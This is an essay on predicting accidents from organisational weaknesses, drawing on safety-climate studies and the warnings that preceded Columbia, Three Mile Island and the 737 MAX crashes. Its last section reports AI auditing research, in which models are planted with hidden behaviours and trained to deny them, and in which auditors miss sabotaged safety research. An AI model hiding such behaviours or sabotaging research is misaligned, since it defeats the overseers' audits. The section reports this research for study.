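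Written records protect well against memory distortion. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect errors in people's memories of the Nixon forecasts because they had the original estimates. A company that dates its risk assessments and keeps them unchanged can check what its managers believed before an accident. The records can't establish what the managers should have believed, and are useful only if people stated their estimates clearly at the time.

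The surest way to prevent outcome knowledge from affecting a judgement is to withhold the outcome. Strohmaier and colleagues mention proposals to split trials into stages, which could let jurors assess a defendant's conduct before they learn about the damage. Safety researchers could similarly mix the records of organisations that later had accidents with those of organisations that did not, and ask reviewers to rank them by risk. Reviewers who had never heard of the Überlingen collision could read Zurich's rosters, manuals and file on the 2001 incident alongside similar records from other control centres. If they couldn't pick out Zurich as more dangerous than most, this would suggest that its weaknesses stood out only after the collision. The test would be difficult to arrange for a famous accident, because the people best qualified to judge the records would probably recognise them.

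## Whether measured organisational weaknesses have predicted later accidents

Researchers can avoid hindsight more simply by scoring organisations first and counting accidents afterwards. This kind of prospective study comes closest to the test Reason set in 1990, when he asked for indicators clearly connected to accidents in many kinds of system. Few researchers seem to have tested a questionnaire designed to find latent conditions this way. Many more have studied a related measure called safety climate, and their results are the best available guide to how well an organisation's measured weaknesses predict later accidents.

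### Why the order of measurement matters

Most researchers have compared surveys with accidents that had already happened, because companies already have those records. But an accident can change how people describe their workplace. Brown and Holmes (1986), cited in *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), found that employees who had experienced an accident thought their managers were less concerned about safety than other employees did. A survey taken after the accidents can't show whether managers' carelessness caused them or whether having an accident changed what employees thought of their managers.

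Hindsight is also a problem when comparing organisations with good and bad safety records. *The contribution of human factors to accidents in the offshore oil industry* (Gordon, 1998) describes a review of research on American mines. Mines with many accidents tended to have poor planning and more conflict over instructions, while those with few had plenty of training. Including the safer mines strengthens the research, but some of the evidence came from miners' own accounts, and the miners presumably knew how often their colleagues got hurt. To answer Reason's question, researchers would have to match organisations doing similar work and judge them from evidence that predates the accidents, such as old rosters and audits.

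### The trials of Tripod Delta

Hudson and colleagues tried the Tripod method on North Sea gas platforms and at a desert drilling operation. According to Gordon, specialist staff on the desert rig rated the rig on each of the general failure types. The team used these ratings to develop a checklist, which it sent to six rigs. It found that training was the main problem and that hardware and defences were the least important.

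People in different jobs disagreed about the rest, so a rig's profile depended partly on who filled in the form. After training, the tool pushers (who run the drilling on a rig) were most worried about incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions, and the drilling supervisors about organisation and procedures. Rig staff thought communication on the rig was good, but office staff thought it was poor.

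These trials showed that staff could rank their organisation's weaknesses without waiting for an accident, but not that rigs with worse scores had more accidents. Gordon gives no accident rates for the six rigs, and six would have been too few for a convincing comparison.

Little published work seems to compare Tripod scores with later accident counts. *TRIPOD DELTA* (1998), a paper for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, is about how managers can control the working conditions that lead to errors. In *Towards a new tool for measuring Safety Management Systems performance* (2006), Cambon, Guarnieri and Groeneweg said they believed Tripod Delta could measure how well a company's safety management works in practice.

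An independent test would be more persuasive, because Shell funded this work and Groeneweg helped create the questionnaire, though neither fact is a reason to dismiss it. Shell and other users may have better unpublished evidence, since they hold both the scores and the accident records. On the public evidence, the claim that Tripod scores predict accidents is plausible but largely unproven.

### Surveys of safety climate

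Safety climate is workers' shared view of how seriously their organisation takes safety. A survey might ask whether managers correct hazards promptly, or whether people feel pressure to put production first. These topics overlap with Tripod's failure types, but climate surveys mostly ask for opinions, whereas Tripod Delta asks about specific recent events. Climate survey results therefore test the general idea that staff can report an organisation's weaknesses in advance, but they test Tripod only indirectly.

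*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes and cites several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. One of these, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), examined a wide range of personal and organisational influences on accidents. Another, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards.

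In the table below, a negative correlation means that a better climate went with fewer accidents or injuries. The figures include a correction for imprecise measurement, which makes them slightly stronger than the raw correlations.

| Meta-analysis | What the researchers compared | Correlation | Evidence combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | A group's climate and its accidents or injuries | −0.39 | 13 results, 421 groups |
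| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of the climate and that person's accidents or injuries | −0.14 | 27 results, 27,639 people |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 11 results, 448 groups |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's injuries and its later climate | −0.29 | 10 results, 251 groups |
| Beus and colleagues | One person's injuries and that person's later view of the climate | −0.16 | 32 results, 16,011 people |

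Christian and colleagues found that group climate was more strongly associated with accidents than any personality trait they examined, including conscientiousness (−0.26). This is encouraging for Reason, who wanted his theory to succeed where accident proneness had failed. But the comparison is not quite fair, because averaging a group's answers removes much of the noise in individual ones.

A larger problem is that "predictor" in this literature often means only that two things are correlated. Christian and colleagues classed most of their studies as "concurrent" rather than longitudinal, and Beus and colleagues point out that researchers have often compared climate with injuries that came before the survey. In 42 of the 53 results they combined, the injuries came first, so only the other 11 are evidence that group climate predicts later injuries.

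Those 11 results support a general prediction. The correlation of −0.24 is smaller than the −0.39 that Christian and colleagues reported, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier injuries predicted later climate slightly more strongly, at −0.29, though Beus and colleagues considered the difference very small. A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found the reverse, with −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for earlier ones, but it mixed group and individual results. It seems safe to conclude that climate and injuries predict each other, and that nobody yet knows which is the better predictor.

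Some surveys also include questions about how dangerous the job is. A roofer can truthfully say that roofing is dangerous without revealing anything about the employer. In studies of injuries that happened before the survey, Beus and colleagues found stronger correlations when the survey had more of these and other irrelevant questions. The surveys used to predict later injuries contained very few of them, so the figure of −0.24 is largely unaffected.

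The correlation also varied widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with later injuries could range from −0.65 in some settings to +0.18 in others. The only topic that consistently predicted injuries was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety, with an average correlation of −0.30. For procedures and communication, both Tripod failure types, the average was +0.19, so groups with better ratings had slightly more injuries. Each of those averages came from only four results and may well be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the suggestion that questionnaires mainly measure the general quality of management and are a poorer guide to which particular weakness needs attention.

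Even if a safety survey does predict injuries, it may add little to what managers already know. A foundry that had many injuries last year will probably have many next year, and its workers may rate its safety poorly because they saw the injuries. If the correlation between a site's injuries in one year and the next were 0.5, the two group figures from Beus and colleagues would imply a correlation of only about −0.11 between climate and later injuries among sites with the same injury record. If the year-to-year correlation were 0.8, it would be almost zero. The 0.5 and 0.8 are hypothetical, but researchers could easily calculate the real figures and use them to check whether a survey improves on predictions from the accident book alone.

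Recent work has done little to strengthen the prospective evidence. Min, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, studied Korean workers, and Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, interviewed 321 production workers and 50 managers or supervisors at four sites in Tanzania. Both studies were cross-sectional, with data collected at a single time. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of building workers in Ethiopia, relies on self-reported injuries and recommends prospective studies.

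### What a correlation of −0.24 is worth

Squaring the correlation shows that climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in later injuries. Even this small share can mean a meaningful difference in injuries between sites with good and bad climates.

In a hypothetical large group of equal-sized sites, the average is 10 injuries a year and climate scores follow a bell curve. The average site in the best or worst fifth therefore scores 1.4 standard deviations from the middle. Multiplying 1.4 by 0.24 gives 0.34, so injury rates should be about a third of a standard deviation above average in the worst fifth and about a third below in the best.

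The number of injuries this implies depends on how much injury counts vary between sites. If the standard deviation is 5 injuries a year, the worst fifth will average 11.7 and the best fifth 8.3, a ratio of 1.4. If it is 10, which can happen when a few sites have far more injuries than the rest, the averages are 13.4 and 6.6, a ratio of 2.

A difference of that size would matter to a company with hundreds of sites, but the survey is much less useful for picking out individual sites. If injury rates also follow a bell curve, about 30% of the sites in the worst fifth for injuries will have been in the worst fifth for climate, compared with 20% if the survey were useless. An inspector who visited only the worst-scoring fifth would therefore miss about 70% of the sites with the worst injury rates. A relationship this weak is close to the "very tenuous" one that Reason expected.

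### From injuries to leaks and fires

Reason developed his theory to explain disasters, but most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues argue that frequent minor injuries dominate companies' safety figures and obscure what could be learned about serious ones. Safe Work Australia, a government body, states in a heading of its report on measuring safety that the rate of injuries causing lost working time "is not a measure of safety". According to an analysis of the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster cited by Gordon, managers had concentrated on frequent incidents that could disrupt production instead of the risk of a catastrophe.

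The safety climate studies can't establish whether the same weaknesses contribute to both minor and serious injuries. Beus and colleagues found a raw correlation of −0.08 between earlier climate and injuries serious enough for official American records, compared with −0.24 in studies that included minor injuries. But the −0.08 came from only two results covering 50 groups, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

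Payne and colleagues studied incidents more like major accidents, namely spills, fires and property damage at a multinational company that handled hazardous chemicals. In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites answered 12 questions about safety. The researchers compared each site's answers with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after.

Only two of the questions were statistically significantly correlated with later incidents. Sites whose staff reported good housekeeping had fewer small fires or explosions (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer of the more serious spills and releases (−0.42). Sites where staff said people corrected safety problems promptly also had fewer of both. Answers about whether operators could shut down equipment, or whether managers concentrated on safety in their inspections, were not significantly correlated with either.

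These results call for some caution. Payne and colleagues compared 12 questions with 12 categories of later incident. About seven of these 144 comparisons should have looked significant by chance alone, and only five did. But all five involved the same two questions and pointed in the expected direction, and the two housekeeping correlations quoted above are too strong to dismiss as luck. The researchers also used the number of incidents at each site and describe no adjustment for the site's size. Larger sites may be untidier and also have more incidents, which could explain the link with housekeeping.

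If the housekeeping result is real, it partly supports Tripod's theory that small everyday symptoms reveal deeper problems. It fits less well with another part of the theory, which the ILO Encyclopaedia illustrates with a dangerous company whose tidy premises would have reassured a visitor. At these chemical sites, a visitor's impression might have been a better guide to danger than most of the survey.

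Oil and gas leaks on Norwegian offshore platforms are another measure, and one closer to disaster than minor injuries because a leak can ignite. Vinnem (2012), in *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry*, reports that several leaks in the previous ten years could have caused catastrophic fires or explosions. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compares a survey of 2,188 people at one oil and gas company with leaks on 28 installations. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks over the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation than technical indicators did.

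This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Reason's side, because it links what staff said beforehand to later leaks, which can start a major accident. But worse scores also correlated with more leaks in the 12 months before the survey, so the staff may partly have been describing leaks they already knew about.

*Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examines whether earlier climate surveys would have warned managers of three major close calls in the same industry. The researchers knew which installations had come close to disaster, but people answered the surveys before the incidents, so hindsight could not have affected their answers. A year before the incidents, only one of the three installations had scored worse than the industry average. Scores changed so little from one survey to the next that the researchers doubted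 managers would have acted on the changes.

Three cases are too few to refute a weak general prediction, which allows for many accidents at places with good scores. But they do show that a manager could not rely much on such a survey to judge a single installation. The two Norwegian findings are compatible because climate scores can be related to leaks across 28 installations without showing which one would come close to disaster.

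### Injuries that nobody reports and warnings that work

All these comparisons depend on accurate counts of accidents and injuries. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. These fears are probably strongest in badly run workplaces. Suppose that a badly run site has 30 injuries and records a third, while a well-run site has 15 and records two thirds. Both will record 10, so a survey that correctly identified the badly run site will seem to have failed.

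Under-reporting of this kind would make climate look less useful than it is. Climate could also look more useful than it is when the same people report both the climate and their injuries, because unhappy workers may answer every question more negatively. This doesn't seem to explain the main results. In the group studies that Christian and colleagues combined, the correlation between climate and injuries was stronger when injuries came from medical or official records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own (−0.21), though only two results used workers' own reports.

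A survey that correctly identifies dangerous sites can also appear to have failed if managers act on its results. Payne and colleagues hoped that safety staff would use poor climate scores to step in "before something disastrous happens". For example, a survey might flag 100 sites that would have 20 serious accidents next year if nobody acted, and clear another 100 that would have 10. If managers make repairs at the flagged sites and halve their accidents, both groups will have 10. A researcher who compares the groups will then find no link between scores and accidents, even though the survey helped to prevent 10 accidents.

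Repairs might help explain why climate predicted injuries less well in studies that counted them over longer periods. Beus and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as changes in technology, working methods and management. Whatever the cause, old scores predict injuries poorly, so a company that wants to use surveys for prediction has to repeat them.

Defenders of these questionnaires could abuse this argument by explaining away any false alarm as a problem that somebody must have fixed. To prevent this, researchers need to record what managers did after each survey. They could also choose at random which flagged sites get extra help first. If the survey predicts accidents, the sites still waiting should have more of them than unflagged sites, and if the help works, the sites that received it should have fewer than those still waiting. It would be unethical to delay fixing an obvious danger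 for an experiment, but few companies can improve training or planning everywhere at once, so some sites would have to wait anyway.

### How far Reason's test has been met

Researchers have partly met the test for common injuries. Some measurements of an organisation are related to its later injuries, which is enough to reject the strongest version of the critics' view, that weaknesses become visible only in hindsight. But Reason wanted a clear connection across many kinds of system and accident. Researchers have found a modest average relationship that varies greatly between workplaces, and they have not shown that these measurements much improve predictions based on past injuries. The most consistent indicator, managers' commitment to safety, is also much vaguer than the particular latent conditions that investigators find after an accident.

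Measured organisational weaknesses have not been shown to predict rare disasters, and direct evidence may never be available. In the company that Payne and colleagues studied, the most serious incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, were too rare to analyse even across 62 sites. Suppose that the average offshore installation has a disaster once in 1,000 years, and that the worst-scoring fifth have twice as many as the best-scoring fifth. Researchers would need about 68 disasters in those two groups to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference by the usual statistical standard, which would take about 1,700 years with 100 installations.

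Hydrocarbon leaks are frequent enough to study. Vinnem and Røed (2012), in *Analysis of HC leaks in 2010*, counted an average of 14 a year on Norwegian installations between 2008 and 2011. At that rate, researchers could confirm a twofold difference in leaks between the best and worst fifths of installations in about 12 years. They would still have to show that a leak is more likely to become a disaster on the installations that have more leaks. Whether a leak becomes a disaster depends on other defences, such as gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves, which a climate survey may not measure.

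## Whether the flaws behind known disasters had been reported beforehand

Documents written before a disaster can also show whether anyone had identified a flaw that contributed to it. Hindsight can't change their contents, but it can influence which ones an investigator selects. Investigators therefore have to weigh a warning by who wrote it, how specific it was, and how many other warnings its recipients were handling.

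### The missing seals at Eastern Air Lines

On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people aboard. Within half an hour the gauges for all three engines showed no oil. The crew suspected the gauges were faulty, because the captain thought the chance of all three engines running out of oil at once was "one in millions". They had already shut down one engine, and the other two then failed. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted an engine and returned to Miami. No one was injured.

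According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), two mechanics had changed the master chip detector on each of the three engines the night before the accident. The detector is a magnetic probe that collects metal particles from the oil, an early sign of engine trouble. Two O-ring seals stop oil leaking past it, and all three detectors lacked them.

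The mechanics usually took detectors with seals already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three from the stockroom, and these had no seals. He installed two of the three by feel. The mechanics then turned each engine over for about ten seconds to check for leaks, but Eastern's later tests indicated that a leak took about twenty seconds to show.

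Eastern had already recorded 12 incidents of missing or badly fitted detectors or seals since September 1981. Eight had forced a crew to shut down an engine, and in four the seals were missing. In December 1981 the airline rewrote its instructions to require new seals at every change and a leak check afterwards. Eight more incidents followed. Each time, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed the mechanic, who was retrained or punished. Yet the night shift's general foreman could not name any mechanic who routinely fitted new seals.

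These warnings were specific about the part, the fault and the airline, but Eastern was also dealing with many other engine shutdowns. Its monthly figures from September 1981 to April 1983 add up to 207 in-flight shutdowns of this type of engine, and the chip detectors accounted for only about 4% of them. Many of the others were false alarms about vibration. After fan shafts broke in some engines in 1981, Eastern had told its pilots to shut an engine down at the first sign of vibration, and these precautionary shutdowns made the chip detector problem harder to pick out.

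The NTSB accepted that the detector shutdowns were a small share of the total, but thought that managers should have recognised a systemic problem from their cumulative number. It also criticised the FAA in a letter to the agency, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984). FAA inspectors had made about 500 inspections of Eastern in eight months, but had treated the incidents as "unique, disconnected events".

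Eastern's managers compared their airline with others that used the same engines, a comparison that accident investigators usually omit. The other airlines followed essentially the same procedure without the same trouble, so the managers concluded that the procedure was sound and the mechanics were at fault. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, use this reasoning to show how easily people explain latent conditions away when they don't know the outcome. But the comparison did show that something was different about Eastern. If its mechanics kept making a mistake that others seldom made, the cause was probably how Eastern trained, supplied or supervised them.

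None of the 12 incidents had affected more than one engine, which may be why they seemed tolerable. Eastern's engineers estimated that mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981, so roughly 1 change in 9,000 went wrong. If mistakes on different engines were independent, they would affect all three engines about once in 700 billion sets of changes. But the same pair of mechanics serviced all three engines on the same night with parts from the same shelf, so one wrong assumption could produce all three mistakes.

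Leveson, Dulac and colleagues describe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* how NASA managers relied on a backup O-ring in the space shuttle Challenger's booster, although the failure of the primary ring led to the failure of the backup.

After the accident, Eastern began issuing the seals in separate packets attached to the detectors and set a minimum time for the leak check. It had no more shutdowns from this cause in the ten months before the NTSB adopted its report. At the old rate, it would have had about four, and the chance of having none would have been about 2%. So the problem could probably have been fixed before May 1983, and the information needed to fix it was already available.

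### Foam and waivers on the space shuttle

The loss of Columbia in 2003 also followed repeated warnings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists six earlier flights on which foam broke off the left bipod ramp, the part of the external tank that also shed foam on Columbia's last flight. NASA had usable pictures of the ramp from only 72 flights, including Columbia's last, and the ramp lost foam on about 10% of them.

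After a shuttle lost foam in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. In October 2002 a piece of foam struck one of the boosters, and photographic analysts recommended classing the event as an in-flight anomaly. That classification would have required NASA to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers rejected the recommendation and ordered a study instead. The study's deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

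At the review before the next flight, managers read on slides that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. This was weak evidence, because only the flights that lost foam tested whether losing it was dangerous. If each foam loss had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have had a 53% chance of six foam losses without a disaster. With foam coming off on a tenth of flights, NASA would lose a shuttle about once in 100 flights.

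The foam was also one of thousands of recorded hazards. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's critical items list had 5,396 entries, including 4,222 for which a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA granted waivers when it could not redesign or replace a component, and 3,233 of the 4,222 had them. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

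About 77% of the most critical items had a waiver, so a waiver was weak evidence that an item would destroy a shuttle. Even if every item that was ever going to destroy one had a waiver, having a waiver would have raised the odds that an item would do so by a factor of only 1.3. Whichever component caused a disaster, anyone searching the files afterward had a good chance of finding that NASA had known about it and accepted the risk.

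But the total also overstates how many problems competed with the foam for managers' attention. A waiver was a standing record of a design weakness, and many may have concerned parts that had never caused trouble, whereas foam had repeatedly come off and hit the vehicle. If, for example, only 20 of the critical items had caused visible damage on several flights, a manager who looked at those first would have had 20 problems to consider instead of 3,233. The actual number of such items would be a better measure of whether the foam stood out than the total is.

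The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the US Navy's programme to prevent flooding in submarines grants very few waivers, and requires approval from people who aren't responsible for the budget or the schedule. *Florida Today* counted 1,672 waivers of flaws in critical shuttle systems when Columbia was launched, about twice as many as when Challenger was lost. The board's figure was much higher, presumably because the newspaper counted differently. NASA reduced the number of waivers after the Columbia accident. In *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the shuttle manager Wayne Hale explained that removing the "clutter" would keep managers' attention on the real problems. However, one member of the Columbia board told *Time* that many of the old waivers were "legitimate".

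### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

The most specific of these warnings came before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, and water escaped for over two hours. The valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve.

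As the reactor lost water, steam formed and pushed some of the remaining water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there. The operators had learned to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, even with the valve open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the supply.

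Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and operators interfered with the emergency water. There was no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later wrote in a memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

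An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar point in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, independently analysed the misleading water level. Together they had identified the fault, the operators' mistake and the likely damage more than a year in advance. But neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC told the companies that ran the plants. Relief valves had also stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident, and the company had not informed its other customers.

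WASH-1400, a 1974 government risk study, had found that small leaks like this one were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could have the same consequences. American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation by the time of the accident, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island calculated from the study that an accident of this kind should have been expected in that time. The study could not be used to predict which plant would have the accident, but the engineers' memos described what its operators would need to know.

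It is harder to say how much these warnings stood out, because the commission's findings don't include a count of the other memos that the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox received in those years, or of how many described accidents that never happened. But the three analyses had an unusual advantage because they explained a real event and came from people in three different organisations.

### Putting a number on a near miss

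The NRC ranks such events through its accident sequence precursor programme, which it started in 1979. Its analysts estimate the probability of core damage given what went wrong. They treat each observed failure as certain and give everything that worked its usual chance of failing. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

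An event like the one at Davis-Besse can illustrate the method, using invented probabilities. The valve has stuck open, so its probability is 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that operators fail to isolate the leak in time. If they do fail, there is a 1% chance that the emergency pumps don't work. If the pumps do work, there is a 10% chance that the operators wrongly cut back the water and don't restore it. The chance of core damage is then

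0.10 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.011,

or about 1 in 92. The operators at Davis-Besse did isolate the leak, but the analyst still counts the chance that they might not have.

The answer depends heavily on how likely the operators are to cut back the water. Operators who haven't noticed a leak are probably also the ones who misread the rising water level, so the true figure could be much higher than 10%, though it could be lower if they have clear instructions.

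| Chance that operators wrongly cut back the water | Chance of core damage in one event | Chance of at least one case of core damage in nine events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 37% |

All three rows are above the 1 in 1,000 level, so the event would rank as significant even if the analyst badly misjudged the operators. But an analyst who left out the operators' mistake would get 0.10 × 0.01, or exactly 1 in 1,000, which is borderline. Before Three Mile Island, only people who knew about Davis-Besse or had read the memos would have had a strong reason to include the mistake.

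The method also works for a latent condition that nothing has triggered yet. Suppose maintenance leaves a backup pump out of action for a tenth of a year, and the plant has an upset in which the pump is needed about once a year. If 1 such upset in 1,000 leads to core damage without the pump, and 1 in 100,000 with it, the flaw has added about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of core damage. Two flaws that look equally serious on a checklist can differ a thousandfold on this measure.

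Precursor analysis is probably the best answer to the complaint that every organisation has countless warnings, because it ranks them by their consequences without waiting for an accident. However, it needs a detailed model of how the plant can fail, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that new or immature technologies may not have one. Such models can also wrongly treat connected failures as independent. The report suggests using precursors to check for this, since connected failures will occur together more often than the model predicts.

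The committee also described how hard it is to decide which events people should report. A high threshold may lead people to leave out something dangerous that nobody anticipated, but false alarms can overwhelm a system with a low threshold until people stop taking it seriously.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

The FAA made a comparable estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. On 29 October 2018, one crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed its nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA ordered airlines to give their pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. In December, FAA analysts estimated that unless Boeing corrected the software, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

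The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

The estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades, and implied one crash in every 9,600 aircraft-years if each aircraft flew for 30 years. About 350 were flying between early December and 10 March, for a total of about 93 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that time was only about 1%. An official could have believed the estimate and still thought there was time for a repair without grounding the aircraft, though a 1% chance of a fatal crash from a single known flaw is very high for a modern airliner.

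The estimate was also probably too low. The analysts had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault. If the true figure was 90, crashes would have been ten times as likely, and the chance of one by 10 March would have been nearly 10%. As in the nuclear example, the estimate depended mainly on a guess about how people would behave in a confusing emergency.

The FAA's number is not evidence that anyone foresaw the first crash, because the FAA produced it in response to that crash. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee described earlier evidence. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which was exactly the flaw. But engineers ask many questions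 while developing an airliner, so judging how much this one stood out would require counting the equally worrying questions that turned out not to matter.

### Unseen flaws and tolerated ones

In all four cases somebody had described an important part of the danger in advance, though people had also missed something.

| Case | What people knew beforehand | What they seem to have missed | What they did about the known part |
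|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern L-1011 | Mechanics kept fitting detectors badly | One night's work could stop all three engines | Blamed individual mechanics |
| Columbia | Foam kept breaking off the same place | Two of the six earlier losses | Accepted the risk |
| Three Mile Island | Operators might cut back the water | A small leak could quickly produce a lot of hydrogen | Didn't tell the plants |
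| 737 MAX, before the second crash | MCAS could crash the aircraft | How many crews would fail to respond in time | Issued instructions and waited for new software |

Flaws that nobody has noticed need different remedies from flaws that people know about and tolerate. The two foam losses were visible in NASA's pictures, but nobody noticed them until the board ordered a search after the accident. More inspection could have found them, but it would have done little for Eastern, whose managers already knew about every incident and had misunderstood the cause. Engineers elsewhere had written about the flaw at Three Mile Island, but the operators had never heard of it. The practice of leaving one controller on duty at Zurich before the Überlingen collision was also a tolerated flaw.

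Reason's supporters can fairly cite these records as evidence that people can identify latent conditions without hindsight. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo describing one before any core had been damaged, and the mechanism later operated almost exactly as predicted. Critics who believe such weaknesses become visible only after an accident have to explain documents like this memo.

These are famous disasters, and investigators looked hard for warnings. The Columbia board's staff examined more than 30,000 documents. In a collection that large, they would probably have found a warning about almost any part that failed. Disaster investigations also leave out warnings that were wrong or that led to a repair, because no disaster followed them. Four cases therefore can't establish how often a warning of this quality comes before an accident, or how often no accident follows one.

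The critics' point is strongest for the shuttle's waivers, which were so common that having one meant almost nothing. It is weaker for Eastern, whose problem had come back eight times after the airline thought it was solved, and for Davis-Besse, where memos explained how a harmless event could have become a serious one. Managers could have used either feature to prioritize warnings without knowing what would happen next. Nobody knows how many false alarms they would also have prioritized, because nobody has examined the harmless warnings in the same files as carefully.

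## How well tests before release predict AI failures

A developer can copy an AI model and test it millions of times before release, which nobody can do with an airline or a chemical plant. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to users. If a model tends to give dangerous or dishonest replies to certain requests, that tendency is a latent condition, and those requests are its triggers.

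Researchers can also plant such a tendency in a model and see whether someone else finds it. Because they know what they planted, they can count how often searchers succeed, and nobody has to judge after an accident whether the flaw was visible.

### Searching for planted flaws

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted flaws in 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some versions on conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it, an approach inspired by a 2025 study by Marks and others. They then trained each version further, in one of two ways, to make it less likely to admit to the behaviour, which gave four versions per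 behaviour.

The searcher was another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent that chose its own next steps. It questioned a flawed model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers counted a search as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, and ran 16 searches on each model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches when it used only ordinary chat. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages of plain text for the flawed model to continue. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped less, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

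Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of searches on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all on those that had also been trained, by the more effective method, not to admit the behaviour. Nobody knows which of these planted flaws a naturally occurring one would most resemble, so the 58% can't be taken as the chance of finding a real flaw. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better at the search.

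Because the model can be copied, a developer can search it again. This helps if the first search missed a flaw by chance, but does little if the method can hardly detect that flaw. Using chat alone, the agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 searches, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Its failures were therefore not independent, and five searches would find less than the 89% of flaws expected if every search had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

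Adding a different method may help more. When the agent could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it found the deference in 41 of 64 searches but the animal welfare behaviour in only 37. A developer who used both methods would miss fewer flaws than one who used either twice as often.

The success rate also leaves out false alarms. A search can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and a developer who didn't know the answer would have to investigate all ten. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and that a search identifies it in 58% of them but also flags 10% of the sound models. The developer would get 29 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Passing the search would only lower a model's chance of being flawed from 5% to 2.4%.

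Researchers have to include cases without flaws to measure false alarms. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors examined research runs one at a time without knowing which were honest and which were sabotaged, and had trouble catching the sabotage.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Some flaws are hard to find because they are rare. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries, but people send popular models billions a day, so a bad reply that never appears in testing may still appear soon after release.

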